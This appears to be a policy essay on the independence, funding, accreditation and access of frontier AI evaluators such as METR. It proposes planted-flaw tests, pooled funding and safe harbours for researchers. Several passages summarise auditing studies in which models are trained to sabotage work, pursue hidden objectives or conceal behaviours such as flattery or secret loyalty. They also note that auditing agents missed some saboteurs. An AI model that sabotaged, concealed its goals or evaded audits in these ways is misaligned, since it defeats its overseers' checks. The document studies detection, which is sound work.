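*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR has told the press that it has about 35 staff. Anthropic employs thousands of people and can revoke METR's access at any time.

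Gyges also examines METR's funding, which recently included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's main backers are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. Such indirect funding would give Anthropic much less influence over METR than its ability to end METR's access.

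METR said that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. The timing is a good answer to the charge that the board seat influenced the investigation, but it doesn't settle who should investigate OpenAI next time. Companies and safety officials also said that the research community has always been small and close-knit and people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

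Ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid, because experience with frontier models is rare and most of it comes from working at the companies that build them. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at Anthropic might exclude most of the people who know how to test its models. An accounting firm can usually find another accountant when one has a conflict of interest, whereas METR may have nobody else who can do the work. This scarcity explains how the ties came about, but an official still has to decide how far to trust the people who have them. It also gives companies a reason to admit evaluators from outside this small group.

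Some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too closely tied to the top companies, according to Curi. The September articles may not have caused this distrust, since nobody measured officials' opinions before and after them. METR kept its access, and by mid-November it had embedded assessments under way or agreed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Because these assessments involve two leading developers, further damage to METR's reputation would now make officials doubt what they hear about both.

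None of the main charges against METR's staff depended on finding an error in their work. An official who can follow the evidence in a report, unlike one who believed it because METR wrote it, still has grounds to believe it after learning whom its author married. In November, most of the key evidence was redacted, so many readers had little reason to believe the report other than that METR wrote it.

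Leicht had predicted attacks of this kind in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Many evaluators share funders with ostensibly independent policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, which Leicht called ready-made ammunition for opponents. Leicht's example was Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's Senate Bill 1047 and was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the conflict had arguably already lost the bill's supporters much political backing.

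Having a government do the evaluations would not secure trust either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre to report to it informally, although the centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Anyone who distrusts the White House now has a reason to doubt the centre's results, however good its tests are.

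### Researchers without an invitation

People without a company's approval can still test its released models, but they may break its rules by doing so. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that leading developers' terms of service prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness. Researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to find out whether the models could threaten national security.

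Suppose a university researcher finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. Reporting it means admitting to a breach of the company's terms. The company could suspend the researcher's account, which would also end any other project that used the model. In principle, it could also sue. The researcher gains little from reporting beyond the satisfaction of having helped, so may sensibly keep quiet or study something else. An invited evaluator can run the same test with the company's permission.

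Companies have a reason for the rules, because someone with bad intentions sends the same prompts as a researcher and can claim to be one. Software companies faced the same problem, and researchers who look for ordinary security flaws now have voluntary promises from companies, established customs for reporting flaws and some protection from the US Justice Department. AI researchers had nothing comparable. In July 2023 many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Stanford HAI found, more than a year after the promise, that none of seven leading developers offered it.

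The restrictive terms are documented, and Stanford HAI says that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. Nobody knows how many tests people abandoned or never began as a result. Stanford HAI cites the chilling effect of social media companies' restrictions on researchers and journalists, but this is an analogy, not direct evidence about AI testing. Some AI companies have loosened their rules for particular projects. For example, Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its safeguards in early 2025, though it chose the target and the dates.

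### Whether evaluations help companies avoid regulation

Some critics object to evaluations no matter how many evaluators companies admit. They think evaluations make companies look responsible and reduce the pressure on governments to regulate those companies.

A test protects people only if a bad result changes what somebody does. When OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht noted that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular test results before release. Developers published worrying findings and released the models anyway, and officials got used to it. Leicht expected sceptics to use this against evaluators later. If o1 did no substantial harm after evaluators raised concerns about it, a sceptic could cite it as proof that evaluators raise false alarms.

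Companies can even benefit from a frightening evaluation result, since a model that can plan a deception or a cyberattack is also a capable product. Leicht thought evaluations that found worrying planning abilities strengthened OpenAI's claim to be on the way to human-level AI.

Critics who fear that AI could cause human extinction also object to where evaluation places the burden of proof. When evaluators look for dangers in a finished model, the company may carry on unless they find one. These critics want the company to show that its work is safe before it starts, and they would rather see donors' money and researchers' time go into campaigning for laws that require this. They also worry that even a correct finding that today's model cannot cause a catastrophe may persuade a legislator to put off a law. The law would take two years to pass, and by then the model would be long out of date.

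Defenders of evaluation reply that a legislature can more easily require a test if methods and organisations for carrying it out already exist. Leicht largely agrees and expects safety laws without evaluations to be blunt and easy to attack.

Some governments have since written outside assessment into their rules. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. These rules answer the claim that evaluators are preparing for laws that will never come, but they answer the complaint about consequences less fully. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer whose model is dangerous could still pass.

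Evaluators have also given regulators arguments to use. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace while its chief executive urged restraint weakened the case for leaving the matter to companies.

Some evidence supports the charge that evaluations lend companies credibility. Amodei named METR when he proposed a system for checking companies' promises, even though, as Gyges objects, METR has no legal power over the companies. Restricting who may evaluate models makes this problem worse, because a company that picks its own evaluators can exclude its harshest critics and still claim outside scrutiny.

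It is much harder to establish whether evaluations have delayed regulation. That would require a case in which legislators gave up a stricter law because evaluators had reassured them. The voluntary White House accord is the closest example. But Curi reported eleven days before the signing that the White House already favoured letting the industry police itself, and that some of its officials distrusted the existing evaluators. An administration with those views would probably have avoided regulation anyway.

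## Ways to make trust follow accuracy

Officials would have less need to rely on an evaluator's reputation if they could look up how often that evaluator had been right. For most AI risks they can't, because nobody has a full list of the dangers in a real model. But researchers can deliberately put a known danger into a model.

### Tests with planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, someone trains a hidden fault into a model and asks evaluators to find it without telling them what it is. Like a flour sample with a known amount of toxin, the altered model provides a known answer against which to check the evaluators' findings.

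Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial. Researchers taught a model about errors in the automated graders used to train AI systems, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to classify the five models and got all five right. The agent's own scores and summaries exposed only one saboteur, because the incriminating transcripts from the other two were lost among the rest.

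This is encouraging, but five models is a small test. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed would get all five right one time in ten. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The auditor was one of the study's authors and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result is weak evidence of how well an outsider would do.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) already provides a larger set of 56 test models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

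The 58% is an average across two kinds of model. The agent succeeded on about 85% of attempts with the half that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which implies a rate of about 31% with the half that had learned from sample conversations. An examiner who planted every flaw through documents could therefore pass an evaluator that misses most flaws planted through conversations.

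Tools that used the models' internals also did worse overall than the best tools that only queried the models. The investigator was a fairly small AI model, so human specialists might make better use of the internals. Still, the result is a reason to check whether deep access helps a particular evaluator. An examiner can do this with a planted-flaw test, by giving the evaluator full access to some models and query-only access to others, then comparing the results.

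*AuditBench* would need changes before anyone could use it to admit evaluators. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success, so nine false alarms did not lower its score. Sheshadri and colleagues have also released the models, so applicants can study them beforehand, which makes the models less suitable for an exam than for practice.

Even a secret test could give misleading results. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and skill at detecting flattery is weak evidence of skill at detecting biological risks. Evaluators may also take more care over a test than over ordinary work, as laboratories reportedly do. A developer could reduce that problem by occasionally including an altered model in a routine evaluation without telling the evaluators, while a neutral body keeps a record of the alteration. The developer would have to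 agree to this and make sure nobody released the altered model by mistake.

### Admission by performance

Suppose a test contains 40 models. Twenty have one planted flaw each and twenty are sound. An evaluator finds 14 of the flaws and reports flaws in 3 of the sound models.

Detection rate = 14 / 20 = 70%

Share of reports that are correct = 14 / (14 + 3) = 82%

The 82% applies only to this test, in which half of the models were flawed. The evaluator raised a false alarm on 3 of 20 sound models, or 15%. If only one real model in five has a serious flaw, then among 1,000 models the evaluator would find 140 of the 200 flawed models and raise 120 false alarms. Only 54% of its reports would be correct. An examiner should therefore publish its false-alarm rate so that officials can combine it with their own estimate of how common flaws are.

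Twenty flaws are also too few to measure a detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 46% to 88%, so the evaluator might miss more than half of all flaws or only about one in eight. If it had found 70 out of 100, the interval would run from 60% to 79%. Both intervals assume that the flaws are independent, so the estimate would be even less precise if the twenty flaws were variations on the same one.

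This matters if a company admits everyone who finds at least 14. An evaluator with a true rate of 60% would pass 25% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would fail 9% of the time. If the weaker evaluator could take three different versions of the test, its chance of passing at least once would rise to 58%, so the examiner should limit retakes. The examiner should also publish every score with its interval, because an official who hears only that an evaluator passed can't tell whether it found 14 or 20.

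### Neutral assignment and pooled payment

A planted-flaw test measures skill, but skilled evaluators may still soften a report to please the company that chose them. In Gujarat, the remedy was to have someone other than the audited company assign and pay the auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a similar scheme in which each leading AI company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also reassign evaluators to a different company after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliated.

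Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, and even under Illinois's Senate Bill 315 developers hire their own auditors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes how one evaluator manages this conflict of interest for now. Apollo generally asks whoever commissions its work to pay a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules prevent Apollo from being paid more for a favorable result, but it still has a reason to please clients who might hire it again.

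A common fund would not help much if companies kept control of access. If the fund sent an evaluator whom OpenAI disliked, OpenAI could give that evaluator a slow account and an unhelpful contact. Companies would have to promise in advance to give any assigned evaluator the same access, or a law would have to require it.

The fund itself could also depend on the companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's reports could stop paying. A multi-year commitment would make this harder.

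Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because any certified team could measure any chimney. METR and SecureBio are not interchangeable in that way, so a fund would need a separate list of evaluators for each kind of risk, and some lists might have only two or three names. Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to have a track record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which newcomers can't get without access. A planted-flaw test would give newcomers another way to qualify.

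*Frontier AI Auditing* considers other sources of money, including insurers, a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, and business customers. It recommends none of them yet because the evidence is limited. Insurers have a reason to assess risks accurately, since they lose money when they underestimate one. But an insurer can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to pay for evidence about a disaster that would cost far more than that.

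### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit overseer modelled on the American body that supervises financial auditors. Government would approve its standards. The overseer would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation from those that failed. One suggested check is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The overseer would thus address both incompetent evaluators and competent ones who cut corners.

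The overseer could itself come to serve the industry it supervises. To prevent this, the paper proposes funding it from several sources, choosing many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the overseer would presumably supervise. Its lead author runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits. AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a good reason to take the rule about outside board members seriously.

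There is demand for some kind of accreditation. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that businesses rely on reputation and personal networks to find an evaluator. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that accreditation is the first thing Brown would build.

Brown (2026), however, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the field doesn't need to reinvent auditing, because ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditing things other than past financial results, already covers independence, evidence and reporting. AI auditors still lack agreed criteria to test against. An auditor can check a claim that a hiring system selects men and women at rates within a stated tolerance of each other, but "the system is fair" is too vague to audit.

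Experience with the European Union's Digital Services Act supports Brown's argument. The Act requires audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. Brown says audit firms could judge whether a platform had followed its procedures but struggled to judge how its algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own. Brown has an interest in the matter, since BABL AI sells audits and lobbied for this approach. But the account fits the experience of laboratories, where accreditation based largely on procedures was a poor guide to accurate results.

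An overseer set up before such criteria exist would probably inspect paperwork, because it could do that without them. It would do better to start by having a second team repeat a sample of evaluations and publishing how often the two teams agreed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Two teams can agree and both be wrong, so the overseer would also need to plant some flaws and check whether evaluators find them.

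### The Forum's minimum conditions

An overseer needs legislation, which may take years, but evaluators can ask for better terms now. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table lists its five conditions and some ways a company could meet each one and still leave a problem.

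| Condition | Problem it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control, no owner or other significant business among frontier companies, and no pay that depends on findings | Leniency in return for money | An evaluator hopes for a job or another invitation |
| Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements | Shared blind spots | The company picks organisations that all use similar methods |
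| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redactions | Readers cannot judge hidden evidence | The company treats most of the evidence as intellectual property |
| Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators have funding that survives an unflattering report | Fear of publishing bad news | The company declines to renew the arrangement and gives no reason |
| Evaluators get the access of senior staff who do similar work, and can speak to employees privately | Evaluators see too little | Employees are afraid to talk |

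The Forum wants evaluators to have deep technical expertise but does not ask for a measured record of finding flaws. A company could meet all five conditions with independent, well-treated evaluators who are not very good at finding flaws.

The Forum cannot enforce its conditions either, and critics doubt that its members are independent enough to write them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes twelve member organisations, many of which share funders and board members or have ties to the AI industry. Its sequel compares the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, with the rules of medical and scientific journals. *PNAS*, a leading journal, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs, so METR's form for its November assessment recorded "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job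 with Anthropic.

Another gap concerns ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a rule that would suit such cases. Someone with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator with a similar tie could contribute analysis while somebody else wrote the conclusion.

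### Publishing the terms and the disagreements

Officials can judge how much to trust a report only if they know what the evaluators were allowed to see. Charnock and colleagues want companies and evaluators to agree on the terms before work starts. A company that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluator why. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt.

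Parts of this are already common practice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it listed the unpublished material it relied on, including internal documents, written answers and employee interviews, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on that material. Apollo Research secured the right to explain its working conditions at OpenAI.

Publishing access terms does no good if officials don't read them. Even if they do, the terms might have little effect, since warnings about flattering AI systems barely changed how far people followed the systems' advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a shorter signal, a scale of four assurance levels. At Level 1, which roughly matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level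 3 or 4. The paper also proposes that a finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example if the company changes the model.

A level is easy to read, but readers could treat it as another seal of approval. An official might take "Level 2" as a grade for the model, when it describes only how closely the evaluator examined it. An evaluator can reduce that risk by describing the level of scrutiny in the same sentence as the conclusion: "We found no sign of sabotage, but relied on transcripts that the company selected."

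Disagreements between evaluators should be just as visible. If METR thinks a risk is low and Apollo Research thinks the evidence is too weak to say, an official learns more from reading both views than from reading a joint statement. Companies could exploit this by publicising every small difference to make all evaluation look unreliable. Evaluators can limit the damage by stating what they agree on and what evidence would settle the rest.

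### Protecting researchers without an invitation

The measures above help people whom a company has already admitted. Others need protection from the company's terms of service. Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or ban researchers who test a model in good faith. This protection would increase the number and variety of evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* supports a narrower version, in which researchers would have to follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits and account suspensions. With protection from lawsuits alone, a researcher whose account was suspended could not finish the work. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had followed the rules.

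Companies could offer most of this now by changing their terms, as many software companies have done. But a company's promise covers only its own actions, and new management could withdraw it.

A safe harbour could fail by being too loose or too vague. A company must still be able to block someone who is plainly collecting weapon recipes. But if researchers find out only afterwards whether they qualified, cautious ones may not start testing. Clear examples of permitted tests would help both companies and researchers. The rules also shouldn't require accreditation, or the safe harbour would become another restriction on who can evaluate models.

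A company whose share price fell after an invited auditor's critical report could sue the auditor, which usually has far less money. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests considering protection for auditors from such lawsuits, but warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable when a model causes harm.

### Shallow access for many and deep access for the tested

A company can match the entry requirement for each kind of access to the risk that access creates, so it doesn't have to choose between a few evaluators and thousands. The tiers below combine several of these proposals and are only an illustration.

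| Who gets in | What they can use | What officials should look for in their reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who accepts the safe-harbour rules | Released models, through ordinary queries | Evidence that others can reproduce |
| Researchers who pass identity and security checks | Higher usage limits and versions with fewer safeguards | Reproducible evidence and published methods |
| Evaluators who pass stricter security checks and planted-flaw tests in their field | Model internals, training records and staff | A measured record, with some of the work repeated by others |

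*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes tiers, but for people's qualifications. Everyone accredited would know the basics of AI systems, auditing and ethics, and some would earn further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs in an audit, such as technical analysis. The paper describes academics as the obvious source of new auditors, since many already have the skills. Its tiers would be a better guide to accuracy if candidates had to find planted flaws as well as learn the standards.

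People can come to treat access tiers as a ranking of evaluators' credibility. Officials may ignore a sound report because its author has only query access, even when anyone could repeat the test in five minutes. A company might also count its thousands of ordinary testers as outside scrutiny while giving none of them useful access. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluation should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

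Researchers also need a way to earn deeper access. The common fund could pay for anyone who has reported, say, three confirmed flaws to take the planted-flaw test. Evaluators with deep access should retake the test regularly, because models and staff change. The drawback is that testing is expensive, since somebody has to keep making new flawed models in every field. Where nobody does, companies will go back to choosing people they know.

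### An experiment on officials

All these designs assume that officials now give too much weight to admission and too little to accuracy. To test this, researchers could show officials the same report, which concludes that a model has no serious flaw, and randomly vary two facts about the evaluator.

Two facts about the evaluator would differ between officials. Some would read that the company admitted the evaluator through a selective process, and others that the evaluator came through an open scheme. The report would state that both kinds of evaluator had the same access, because an official could reasonably place more trust in an evaluator who had seen more. Some officials would also read that the evaluator found 180 of 200 flaws in planted-flaw tests, others that it found 80 of 200, and the rest would get no record. The evaluators would have invented names, so that the reputation of a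 real evaluator such as METR could not affect the answers.

A record of 200 flaws works better than one of 20, because 20 flaws would leave the true detection rate so uncertain that an official might still reasonably treat admission as a useful clue.

Officials would also read that 20% of similar models have a serious flaw and that the evaluator raises false alarms on 10% of sound models. They would then estimate the chance that this model has a flaw and decide whether to pay for a second check from a fixed budget. After a clean report, that chance is 2.7% if the evaluator finds 90% of flaws and 14.3% if it finds 40%. If officials' trust followed accuracy, their estimates for the two records would therefore differ by about 12 percentage points, and whether the evaluator was admitted would barely change them.

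The results would support the claim that restriction gives evaluators unearned trust if officials who read the same record estimated a lower risk and bought fewer second checks when the company had admitted the evaluator. The most striking result would be if officials trusted an admitted evaluator with 80 finds more than an outsider with 180.

The claim would be wrong, at least for these officials, if their estimates followed the record and admission changed neither estimates nor purchases. It would also be wrong if admission made them more suspicious. To show that admission has no effect, the study would need a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters. A statistically insignificant result would not be enough, because a small study could miss a real effect.

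Admission might affect trust only among officials who saw no record of an evaluator's accuracy. That would suggest they use admission in place of the missing record, which can be sensible, and that publishing records would largely solve the problem.

If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 250 officials in each of the six groups, or 1,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of admission within one of the three record conditions. Combining the three conditions would give an interval of about 2 points either side of the estimate. A sample of this size is feasible, since the American survey by Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos had 1,713 participants. Researchers should also run a version in which the report warns of a danger, because officials may judge alarming reports differently.

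This experiment tests only the trust half of the claim. To test the accuracy half, researchers would give the same flawed models to evaluators whom companies have admitted and to qualified evaluators whom they haven't. Both groups would work once with equal access and once with the access they normally get. If the admitted evaluators found no more flaws and raised no fewer false alarms in either round, they wouldn't deserve any extra trust. If they did better only with their usual access, the access would explain the difference, and a company could get the same benefit by giving it to other evaluators.
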